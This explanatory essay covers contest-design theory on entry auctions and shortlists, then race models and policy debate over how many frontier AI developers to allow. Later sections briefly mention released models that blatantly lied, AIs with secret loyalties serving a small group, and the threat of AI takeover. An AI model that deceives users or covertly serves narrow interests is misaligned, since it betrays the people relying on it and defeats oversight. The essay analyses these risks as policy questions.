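Some real problems offer only a few distinct approaches. The longitude contest had two main ones, one based on the position of the moon and the other on an accurate clock. After Soviet-made missiles shot down American-built aircraft in the 1973 Yom Kippur War, General Dynamics worked on electronic countermeasures, while McDonnell Douglas, Northrop and later Lockheed tried to build aircraft that radar could hardly detect.

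The bonus tournament depends on suppliers doing the research once they have joined, which the main version of the model assumes. The buyer must also know enough about the possible approaches to set the gap between the prices. If research is cheap, the buyer may still gain from inviting many suppliers. Four suppliers spread evenly along the line would raise the average value of the best innovation from 90 to 95, which would be worthwhile if the two extra suppliers cost the buyer less than 5 in total.

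## Whether the designer can pick the right entrants

The arguments for a small field mostly assume that the designer admits the best contestants, but designers often can't tell who they are. Firms usually know their own costs better than the designer does. A fixed entry fee might keep weaker contestants out, but Giebe (2010) points out in *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction* that setting the right fee takes a lot of information, and that the wrong fee attracts too many contestants or too few.

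A possibly better method is for the sponsor to announce the number of places and auction them. The firms that expect to profit most should bid the most, but Fullerton and McAfee showed that ordinary auctions often fail to select those firms. They designed an auction that does.

### Why an ordinary auction can pick the wrong firms

McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, explains the problem with an example of an auction of radio spectrum for mobile phones. A government sells three licences, at most one per firm, in a market that can support only two firms, so the weakest of the three licensees will go out of business. The three highest bidders win, and each pays the fourth-highest bid.

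Suppose stronger firms bid more, and one firm considers lowering its bid slightly. This makes a difference only if the firm drops from third place to fourth. In that case the other two winners are both stronger, so the firm would have gone out of business with a licence and is better off without one. The same reasoning applies to any bid above zero, which suggests that firms should bid nothing. But if they all bid nothing, each would want to bid a little more to get a licence. So there is no equilibrium in which the strongest firms reliably win.

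A research tournament is less extreme, because even the weakest entrant has some chance of winning. Suppose that the sponsor sells two places in a tournament with a prize of 100, that taking part costs nothing beyond the research, and that both winners of the auction pay the third-highest bid. Firms know only their own costs when they bid, but learn each other's before they start their research. A firm with a cost per draw of c, facing a rival with a cost of y, then expects a profit of

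100(y/(c + y))².

The firm's bid matters only when the firm barely wins entry, and in that case its rival must have lower costs. So the firm should bid the average profit it would make against a lower-cost rival.

If costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this comes to 11.4 for every firm. A firm with a cost of 0.2 would make more than a firm with a cost of 0.8 against the same rival. But when the lower-cost firm only just gets in, its rival's costs are even lower, and the two effects cancel out. The sponsor therefore can't tell from the bids which firms are best.

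The auction does work if costs are evenly spread between 1 and 2. The lowest-cost firms then bid 25 and the highest-cost firms 18.3, because a firm that just gets in can't face a rival with costs much below its own. More generally, Fullerton and McAfee show that the auction picks the lowest-cost firms when ch(c)/H(c) falls as c rises, where H(c) is the share of firms with costs below c and h(c) is its density. When the ratio stays the same or rises, the auction can't do so reliably. A sponsor would need to know how costs are distributed across the industry to tell which case applies.

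The problem is worse when firms differ in what they have already invented. If the prize is worth 20 draws and one entrant already has a result in the top 5 percent or so, further research isn't worthwhile for anyone. A firm with a result that good would be certain to lose if it only just got in, because the other entrant's result would be better, so it should bid nothing even though it is one of the strongest firms. Fullerton and McAfee prove that the auction can never reliably select the firms with the best starting positions.

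Firms may also bid for a place to keep a rival out. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 and two competing firms would earn 40 each. The monopolist would pay up to 60 for a second licence, while a newcomer would pay at most 40. McAfee notes that this advantage can disappear when several large firms are already competing. Each benefits if another buys the licence and keeps output down, so none wants to pay for it alone. In both models he studied, small firms then tend to win.

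### Making every bidder pay

Fullerton and McAfee's solution is an all-pay entry auction. The highest bidders get the places, but every firm pays its bid, including those that don't get in.

A firm that narrowly wins a place in an ordinary auction may regret it, because it pays only if it wins. In the all-pay auction, it pays whether or not it wins, so it is always glad to get a place. Raising its bid costs the firm money for certain and slightly improves its chance of a place. That improvement is worth more to a stronger firm, so stronger firms bid more.

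Suppose four firms bid for two places in the example with costs between 0 and 1. A firm with a cost of 0.2 has a 90 percent chance of getting in and bids 10.2. A firm with a cost of 0.8 has a 10 percent chance and bids 1.2. In an ordinary auction, the sponsor could not tell the two firms apart.

When firms differ in their starting positions, a place in the contest may be worth nothing to a firm that barely gets in. The sponsor therefore pays every entrant a small amount, so that a place always has some value. This doesn't raise the sponsor's expected cost, because firms bid more to enter. If each of the two entrants receives 5, total bids rise by 10. When an ordinary auction works, the all-pay auction costs the sponsor the same on average.

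McAfee did not know of any all-pay auction in use, and it would be hard to persuade firms to pay for places they don't get. The nearest equivalent may be requiring firms to write a detailed proposal or build a prototype, which Giebe compares to an entry auction. As in an all-pay auction, rejected firms don't recover what they spend, but here the sponsor doesn't receive the money. In the example with four firms, auction bids would bring the sponsor 22.7 on average, nearly a quarter of the prize.

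### When an ordinary auction is enough

Giebe describes a case in which the value of a place doesn't depend on who else gets one. A firm's ability works like free draws, added to the draws the firm pays for. If the prize is 100, a draw costs 1 and there are two contestants, each wants 25 draws in total. A firm with an ability of 10 pays for 15, and a firm with an ability of 5 pays for 20. They are equally likely to win, so before fixed costs the abler firm expects a profit of 35 and the other 30. Neither figure depends on the rival's ability, so an ordinary auction selects the ablest firms.

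In this model, the best number of firms can be more than two, because each added firm brings free draws as well as a fixed cost. Suppose there are ten applicants, whose abilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 free draws. The sponsor should admit two if the fixed cost is half the cost of a draw, and four if it is a fifth. In the second case, admitting eight would produce the largest combined gain for the sponsor and the firms. The sponsor stops at four because the highest losing bid sets the price of a place, and each added place lowers that price for everyone.

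The prize has to be large enough that even the most able entrant pays for some research. Otherwise firms have to guess how able their rivals are, and may bid high to look strong so that rivals try less. The published version, Giebe (2014), finds that the sponsor gets the same innovations from a fixed prize as from an auction at the end of the contest, whether or not the firms learn each other's abilities. This result again assumes that ability can fully replace effort.

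Even if the sponsor admits the right firms, it may not receive their best work. In Ding and Wolfstetter's model, a firm can withhold its innovation from the contest and later bargain with the sponsor for half of the innovation's extra value over its rival's. Suppose that innovations are worth anything from 0 to 1 and the prize is 0.10. If its rival always submits, a firm with an innovation worth more than 0.4 does better by withholding it. The sponsor would have to raise the prize to 0.25 to be sure of receiving every innovation. A prize just large enough to attract two firms can therefore leave the contest with only the poorer entries.

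### Two papers on shortlists that disagree

A designer that can judge ability for itself doesn't need an auction and can draw up a shortlist instead. The start-up investor Y Combinator does this when it uses a short form to pick about 7 percent of applicants for interview. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) study this kind of selection in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, and Liu and colleagues use the same model.

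In that model, the designer admits the most able contestants from n applicants, whose abilities come from a distribution that everyone knows. Each unit of effort is less burdensome for a more able contestant. If there is a single prize, the contestant who exerts the most effort wins it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that every contestant makes the most effort when the designer admits everyone. Liu and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants the highest single effort should admit only two. Both groups claim their result holds for any distribution of ability and a wide range of cost functions, so the two results can't both be right.

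They differ over what contestants infer from making the shortlist. Suppose that the designer admits two applicants, and that one of them has ability a. If its rival has a lower ability, z, then the other n − 2 applicants must all be weaker than z. If the rival is stronger, the others need only be weaker than a. The likelihood that the rival has ability z is therefore proportional to the original density at z, multiplied by

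F(z)ⁿ⁻² if z is below a, and F(a)ⁿ⁻² if z is above a,

where F(z) is the probability that an applicant's ability is below z. Liu and colleagues use both factors. Sun and colleagues use the factor for weaker rivals but replace the one for stronger rivals with 1. They reason that if a contestant made the shortlist, any stronger applicant must have made it too. That is true, but the contestant's own admission also shows that few applicants are stronger, and their formula leaves this out.

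The omission makes the density jump at the contestant's own ability. With ten applicants and abilities evenly spread between 0 and 1, a contestant with an ability of 0.5 would think a rival at 0.51 about 300 times as likely as one at 0.49, when the correct figure is 1.2 times. This contestant has a 10 percent chance of being the stronger of the two, but under Sun and colleagues' formula the chance is 0.04 percent. Such pessimistic beliefs could explain why shortlisted contestants seem to give up.

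A small example shows that Sun and colleagues' theorem can fail. With three applicants and a prize of 1, admitting all three gives an expected top effort of 0.33. Admitting only two raises it to 0.43 under the correct beliefs, and contestants of every ability work harder. Under the beliefs Sun and colleagues assume, admitting two would lower it to 0.29.

### Why the other result fails too

Liu and colleagues have the right beliefs, but their formula for effort runs into a different problem. If there are ten applicants, the designer admits two, and the prize is 1, a contestant with ability a should make an effort of

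∫₀ᵃ 9t/(9 − 8t) dt.

For a contestant with an ability of 0.9, this is 1.02. Each unit of effort costs it 1/0.9, so it spends 1.14 for an even chance of winning a prize of 1. It would lose money even if it were certain to win, so it would do better to make no effort.

The formula adds up effort in steps, adding at each level of ability the effort that a contestant of that ability would make to beat rivals just below it. But a contestant with an ability of 0.9 gains little from the lower steps, because a rival who also made the shortlist is probably strong. Matching the effort of a contestant with an ability of 0.7 would take an effort of 0.49, although its rival has an ability below 0.7 only about 5 percent of the time. Under the formula, a contestant can't gain by making slightly more effort, but it might gain by making less.

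When abilities are evenly spread and the designer admits two contestants, the formula describes an equilibrium if there are three applicants, but not if there are four or more. The figure of 0.43 comes from the three-applicant case.

Liu and colleagues predict that the improvement in top effort from a shortlist grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants, and that the improvement in total effort grows in proportion to the number of applicants. This growth is also impossible when ability has an upper limit. Contestants can always make no effort, so in equilibrium their combined expected cost of effort can't exceed the prize, which is 1. If no ability is above 1, each unit of effort costs at least 1, so expected total effort can't exceed 1. Admitting all ten applicants gives an expected top effort of 0.45 and an expected total of 0.82, so a shortlist could at best roughly double the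 top effort or raise the total by 22 percent.

Their advice to admit up to about 32 percent of applicants to maximize total effort relies on the same formula, so neither paper's theorem is a sound guide to how many contestants to shortlist. *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions* (2025) finds a related problem in first-price auctions where the seller screens bidders using imperfect predictions. A standard condition for an equilibrium in which stronger bidders bid more holds only in special cases, such as when the seller admits everyone.

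There is still good reason to think a shortlist of two can help. Sun and colleagues describe a method, adapted from Moldovanu and Sela (2006), in which the designer randomly divides the applicants into two groups and admits the most able from each. A contestant who makes the shortlist learns nothing about the other group, so the problem with beliefs doesn't arise. With ten applicants, this method raises the expected top effort from 0.45 to 0.52, even though it leaves out the second most able applicant 44 percent of the time. With 100 applicants, the increase is from 0.50 to 0.65.

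As the number of applicants grows, the improvement approaches one third. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports the same limit for its two-person shortlist, and its simulations come close to it with eight applicants or fewer. The limit also equals the gain in an all-pay auction between identical contestants, where the best effort is a third higher with two contestants than with a very large field. But the paper gives an example in which a longer shortlist is better, so two isn't the best number for every distribution of ability.

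### What a designer without good information risks

These gains depend on the designer being able to compare applicants. The table shows the results for ten applicants when the designer can compare only some of them. As before, the prize is 1 and abilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

| Who competes | Applicants the designer has to assess | Expected top effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two chosen at random | 0 | 0.25 |
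| Five chosen at random | 0 | 0.40 |
| All ten | 0 | 0.45 |
| The abler of each of two random pairs | 4 | 0.38 |
| The ablest of each of two random groups of three | 6 | 0.45 |
| The ablest of each of two random groups of four | 8 | 0.49 |
| The ablest of each of two random groups of five | 10 | 0.52 |

A designer that picks two of the ten applicants at random loses 0.20 compared with admitting everyone, while one that assesses all ten before picking two gains only 0.07. It has to assess six to do as well as admitting everyone. If it can't assess anyone and has room for only some of the applicants, it should admit as many as it can, since five chosen at random do nearly as well as all ten.

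The assessments don't have to be perfect. *When Everyone Can Submit* tested a designer whose estimates were weighted 60 percent on true ability and 40 percent on random noise. The designer sometimes rejected very able applicants, but the shortlist still raised the best performance. A sponsor with a useful record of applicants' past work may therefore know enough to restrict entry, though it would need to know more to set a handicap for the strongest contestant.

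A designer with no such record could hold a preliminary round, but contestants may then change how hard they try in order to influence who gets through and what their rivals infer. Sun and colleagues argue that there is no equilibrium in which all contestants follow the same strategy and the more able ones try harder in both rounds. But their proof uses the same mistaken beliefs, so it doesn't settle whether such an equilibrium exists.

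A designer also cannot count on the market to correct a bad choice. The US Federal Communications Commission gave out licences for one of two cellular frequencies by lottery, hoping that the winners would sell them to the firms that could use them best. McAfee saw little reason to believe that those firms ended up with the licences, and many licences changed hands only through mergers.

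## Arguments for few and for many frontier AI developers

A government that licensed AI developers would also have to choose among applicants, but it would first have to decide whether it wanted few or many. Sponsors in contest theory want the best research for their money. People who want fewer AI developers mostly want safer research, while many people who want more developers worry about who would control the results. Both sides are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

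Some arguments for having few or many developers concern the number itself. Others concern factors that often accompany it, such as how close the race is or how much developers know about each other. A government might be able to change those factors without capping the number of developers.

### Why more teams may take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal argument for having few developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first AGI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

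A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team's own AI becomes more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

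s = µ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, it is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. The number of teams itself raises the risk, because each team in a larger field is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams (n), because the two appear only as a product. Halving either reduces the risk by the same amount. If e were 0.2 instead of 1, all five teams would take full precautions.

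The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e set to 1. When µ is 10, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 1, 2 teams | µ = 1, 5 teams | µ = 10, 2 teams | µ = 10, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
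| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

In the middle row, five teams are safer than two when µ is 10. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In the bottom row, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the size of the lead. The most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more cautious than its lead allowed, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. Extra teams raise the risk because they make a close runner-up more likely. In this model, a cap that left two evenly matched firms would produce no safety, while five firms with a clear leader could be perfectly safe.

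### Race models from 2026

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) assumes that each lab puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how much of the rest to spend on making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but a lab that advances faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

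Gan calibrates the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months. The scenario has three companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The levels in the table are therefore only illustrative, and comparisons between rows are more informative.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Probability of catastrophe |
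|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, head start doesn't count | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common speed limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

An additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also makes each lab responsible for a smaller share of the total danger, so a lab gains less safety by slowing down. This second effect depends on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, a fourth lab makes the others race slightly less hard. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, because a catastrophe can start at one more lab.

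A fifth lab makes no difference in the table because four labs already race as fast as they can. A single lab would have nobody to beat, and by Gan's formula it would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common speed limit. Going from two labs to one would therefore lower the risk by 47 percentage points, compared with 28 for going from five to two.

But in this model, removing one of three labs does slightly less good than making a head start count half as much, and far less than a common speed limit. Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the speed limit, because no lab could get ahead.

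The value of a head start in practice is uncertain. In Lawfare, critics of the race metaphor argue that competitors quickly copy advances in AI. They also see few network effects, which would help a leader stay ahead by making its product more useful as more people use it. If they are right, labs have less reason to race, and a cap would remove less risk.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm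 whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra money on precautions, but more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. By the same logic, restricting computing power could make AGI less safe when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help even though it adds a competitor, so developers' goals can matter more than their number.

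Even two firms may race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In one pattern of behavior, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races. According to Gan, this restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, secrecy has the opposite effect, probably because teams in that older model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other's restraint.

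Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. Competition can also delay release, when firms wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A cap that admitted two firms with nearly identical methods could therefore leave much of the danger of early release in place.

### Would many developers compete without a cap?

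A race might limit its own numbers. Suppose that each team cares about winning and will spend any amount that doesn't leave it with an expected loss. The prize is 100. If a team spends x units of effort and all teams together spend X, it wins with probability x/(X + 10), where the 10 allows for the chance that the problem defeats everyone. A team that pays 1 per unit of effort breaks even when

100x/(X + 10) = x, which gives X = 90.

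A rival that pays 1.25 per unit breaks even when X is 70. The stronger team therefore spends 90, and the weaker one stays out because it would lose money. Only equally strong teams could compete, so the field would probably be small even without a cap.

This result depends on the stronger team preferring victory to money. If it maximizes its profit while its rival still tries to win, both teams compete, with the stronger spending 16 and the weaker 54.

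A government could use a tax to discourage such a race. Taking half the prize would lower the stronger team's break-even point from 90 to 40, and taking 90 percent would lower it to zero. The tax could be low for a safe AGI and high for a dangerous one, but the government would have to tell them apart and collect the money after a dangerous one was built. The government could also buy advanced AI itself, on condition that developers build in safeguards and cooperate. But paying for partial successes would not slow the race. If this added 20 to the value of the prize at the same odds, the stronger team would spend 110 instead of 90. A government could use either taxes or purchasing conditions without setting the number of developers, because both act on what developers can gain.

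The field still has more than two developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a dozen suppliers share the usage of frontier models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and that the largest has 19 percent. Of the 164 frontier models in the paper's 2025 sample, Chinese organizations released 79 and American ones 68. These counts cover more than the few most capable systems, but they suggest that an American cap would not apply to a large number of developers.

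### Does one bad project spoil the rest?

The debate over one project or several has mostly concerned the United States and its allies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, considers merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader. It tentatively concludes that centralizing in this way would do more harm than good, and that nobody should be very confident that it would be good.

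In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a critic compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. The critic thinks one dangerous AI could be enough for a catastrophe, because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. If each draw carries a 5 percent risk, three independent projects carry a 14 percent risk and six carry 26 percent. The risk rises with the number of projects even if nobody is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related argument about competing states that accept a high risk rather than fall behind, and calls the result "global Russian roulette".

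A Forethought author replied that one good project might save the others. A responsible lab could discover how to make AGI safe and share the method, or produce evidence of danger that no competitor could ignore. If each project independently has a 40 percent chance of making its AGI safe, and one success is enough, having five projects instead of one raises the chance of a safe outcome from 40 to 92 percent. If a single failure is fatal, all five must succeed, and the chance falls to 1 percent.

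Both calculations assume that the projects' results are independent. If all five used the same methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, so having five instead of one would add little to the danger or to the chance that at least one succeeds. The safety benefit of having more developers therefore depends on how different their approaches are, as well as on their number.

It also depends on whether a successful lab would share what it learned. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors and had seen little sign of a "race to the top" on safety, in which companies compete to look more responsible. The critic later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers had still used them. Forethought's author agreed that this weakened the case for relying on customers and had become more worried about racing, but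 still thought two projects were probably better than one, and two better than six. The author also thought the balance could reverse once AI became able to design world-ending weapons.

A single project would also be a single point of failure. One participant was more worried about a dangerous AI with no rivals than about one that had to contend with powerful, safe AIs. Others feared that the government would put the wrong person in charge. A second project would give some protection against either problem if it had different leadership and was strong enough to counter the first.

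Two commentators disagreed about whether centralization had slowed fusion research by reducing the variety of approaches. One blamed decades of slow progress on funders who had concentrated on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor that is expensive to build at scale. The other thought the real obstacle was a lack of good materials and electronics, and that research had become centralized because fusion was hard. The example is therefore weak evidence that having fewer projects slows research. If having fewer projects does slow research, people who want more time for safety work would count that in favor of a single project.

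### Would fewer projects be easier to secure and stop?

Thieves need to break into only one project to steal an advanced AI. The urn critic gave an example in which an attack on a single project has a 50 percent chance of success. If attackers must divide their efforts among three projects, their chance against each might fall to 33 percent, but their chance of breaking into at least one would rise to 70 percent.

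Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects China to try harder. A large government project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several private companies combined. The US government could instead provide or require strong security at every company. One author thought it could do this for two to five projects. On that view, the quality of security matters more than the number of projects, at least until there are too many for the government to protect.

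Fewer projects may also be easier to stop, because fewer people have to agree. But a government that closely supervised several companies could order them all to pause. Forethought suggests that a central body could have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. The critic replied that rules this strict amount to centralization. The disagreement is partly over the definition, because Forethought calls development centralized only when one project does all the initial, large-scale training. Several companies that need permission to train would still be separate centers of power.

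National rules can't stop a race between countries. Merging American projects could give the United States a larger lead over China and more time to slow down near the end of the race. But it could also prompt China to centralize and speed up, so Forethought considers the overall effect on that lead unclear.

One Forethought author thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was stronger than the case for merging American ones, since the US government can regulate competition between its own companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might develop AGI together and includes a draft treaty. In the earlier discussion, one author had called such cooperation between the US and China very unlikely.

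### Who would control the result

Forethought reaches this conclusion mainly because a single project would concentrate power. It would control far more resources than any one of several competing projects. It could also keep its best systems for itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to stay in business. It would probably also work more closely with the government, which would leave the country with fewer independent centers of power.

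Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or a small group. With only one project, few outsiders would have the expertise to find them. Forethought fears that, at worst, a small group could use the AI to seize power permanently. But competition can also weaken internal checks, because executives in a close race may find it easier to justify skipping them.

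The argument about losing outside experts depends on the number of developers, but a second capable developer would already restore some of that protection. The balance-of-power argument requires developers to have similar capabilities, because two developers don't balance each other if one is far ahead. This requirement conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the most dangerous race is a close one between teams that know each other's strength. Forethought suggests that governments could make the leader sell older AI models to its competitors to keep it from getting too far ahead. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, such a rule would reduce safety as it spread power.

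A single project could be designed to have less power. One proposal would limit it to training the basic models and testing their safety, and leave more than five private companies to adapt the models and sell access to them. The project alone could then make the models more capable, but it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Forethought doubts that rules like these would hold once the project became powerful, since competition wouldn't force it to obey them.

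Concentrated power matters most if people remain in control of AGI. One commentator pointed out that if an AI takeover is likely, the number of projects close to AGI matters less than the care taken by the first to succeed. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 percent. They acknowledge that a large enough danger could outweigh their concern about power, though they doubt that it does. Someone who accepted the 75 percent in Gan's scenario could agree with all their arguments about power and still want a single project.

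### Regulators and incumbents

Another objection to having few developers is that they might capture their regulator, so that it protects them instead of the public. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one participant warned that competition was already increasing lobbying for deregulation, and thought that competition helped large AI providers set standards for everyone else. These concerns are about how large the companies are and how fiercely they compete, and both could arise without a cap.

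A cap could make the problem worse, though. Each licence would be worth more if there were fewer, so companies would have more reason to lobby for one and to keep others out. A regulator with only two licensees might also depend on them for most of what it knew about the technology, and it couldn't easily shut one down without creating a monopoly.

The same study proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. The members would police each other, share safety research and set minimum standards. A small group would probably find this easier to organize, and each member would have a direct interest in the others' safety. But the group could also set standards that no newcomer could afford to meet.

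## What licensing regimes do to the number of AI developers

As of December 2026, no known law or official proposal limits how many companies may develop frontier AI. Governments have instead made developers register, submit to tests or seek approval for particular models. These rules can still reduce the number of developers, because some companies won't meet the requirements or won't be able to afford them.

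### How a rule can affect the number without stating one

With a cap, the government picks the number of developers. If it issued three licences, a fourth company would have to wait for one to become free, however careful it was. With an open licence, anyone who meets a standard may develop AI, so the number depends on how hard the standard is to meet and could range from none to dozens.

A threshold on computing power determines which developers need a licence or must follow the rules, and exempts smaller ones. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a chip does 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organization, had counted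 more than 30 such models by mid-2025, up from one, GPT-4, in early 2023.

Compliance costs can reduce the number of developers even if every applicant gets a licence. In the lottery contest, each of n identical firms competing for a prize of 100 expects to gain 100/n² before fixed costs, so firms enter only if this covers their fixed cost. A fixed cost of 1 leaves room for ten firms, a cost of 4 for five, and a cost of 25 for two. Rules that raised the fixed cost from 1 to 4 percent of the prize would therefore halve the number of firms.

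A cap of five would leave the same number of firms as rules that raise the fixed cost to 4, but with much higher profits. With a fixed cost of 1, each licensee would expect to make 3, whereas under the rules each firm would just break even. A company that was sure of a licence should therefore prefer a cap to expensive rules. It might still prefer expensive rules to none if it could meet them more cheaply than a newcomer could.

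Compliance costs can have a large effect on how many products enter and stay in a market. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the entry of new ones. But many of those apps earned very little. The same legal bill would be minor for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so compliance costs probably matter less for frontier developers than for smaller ones, unless the rules also delay releases.

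### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He didn't propose how many companies should get licences. Asked about concentration, he said he expected only a few companies to build the most capable models. He thought a small group would be easier to watch, but wanted enough companies for consumers to have a choice.

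That month Microsoft published a similar plan, which would also have required licences for the data centres that train the most capable models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. Any company could get a licence, provided it tested its models before release, managed their risks and reported incidents.

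Critics soon described licensing as protection for incumbents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman and also wanted a new agency, warned that heavy requirements could keep small companies out. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI executives stood to profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused large companies of using fears about AI to get rules that would hold back open-source competitors.

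The critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away its models at the time. Altman had also told the senators that new rules shouldn't burden small companies and open-source developers. That would protect most start-ups, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Blumenthal and Hawley continued to pursue regulation, but through a different mechanism. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy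 testing programme before selling them.

The proposals that do imply a number came from outside government. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This amounts to a worldwide cap of one developer above a certain level of capability, though companies could still develop AI below that level. No government has adopted the plan.

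### What the United States did in 2026

The US government began to control the release of frontier models in June 2026, without passing a licensing law. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

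The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not have created one without a statute to support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Ten days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on June 12, that required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US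 Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never to stop all foreigners from using a commercial product.

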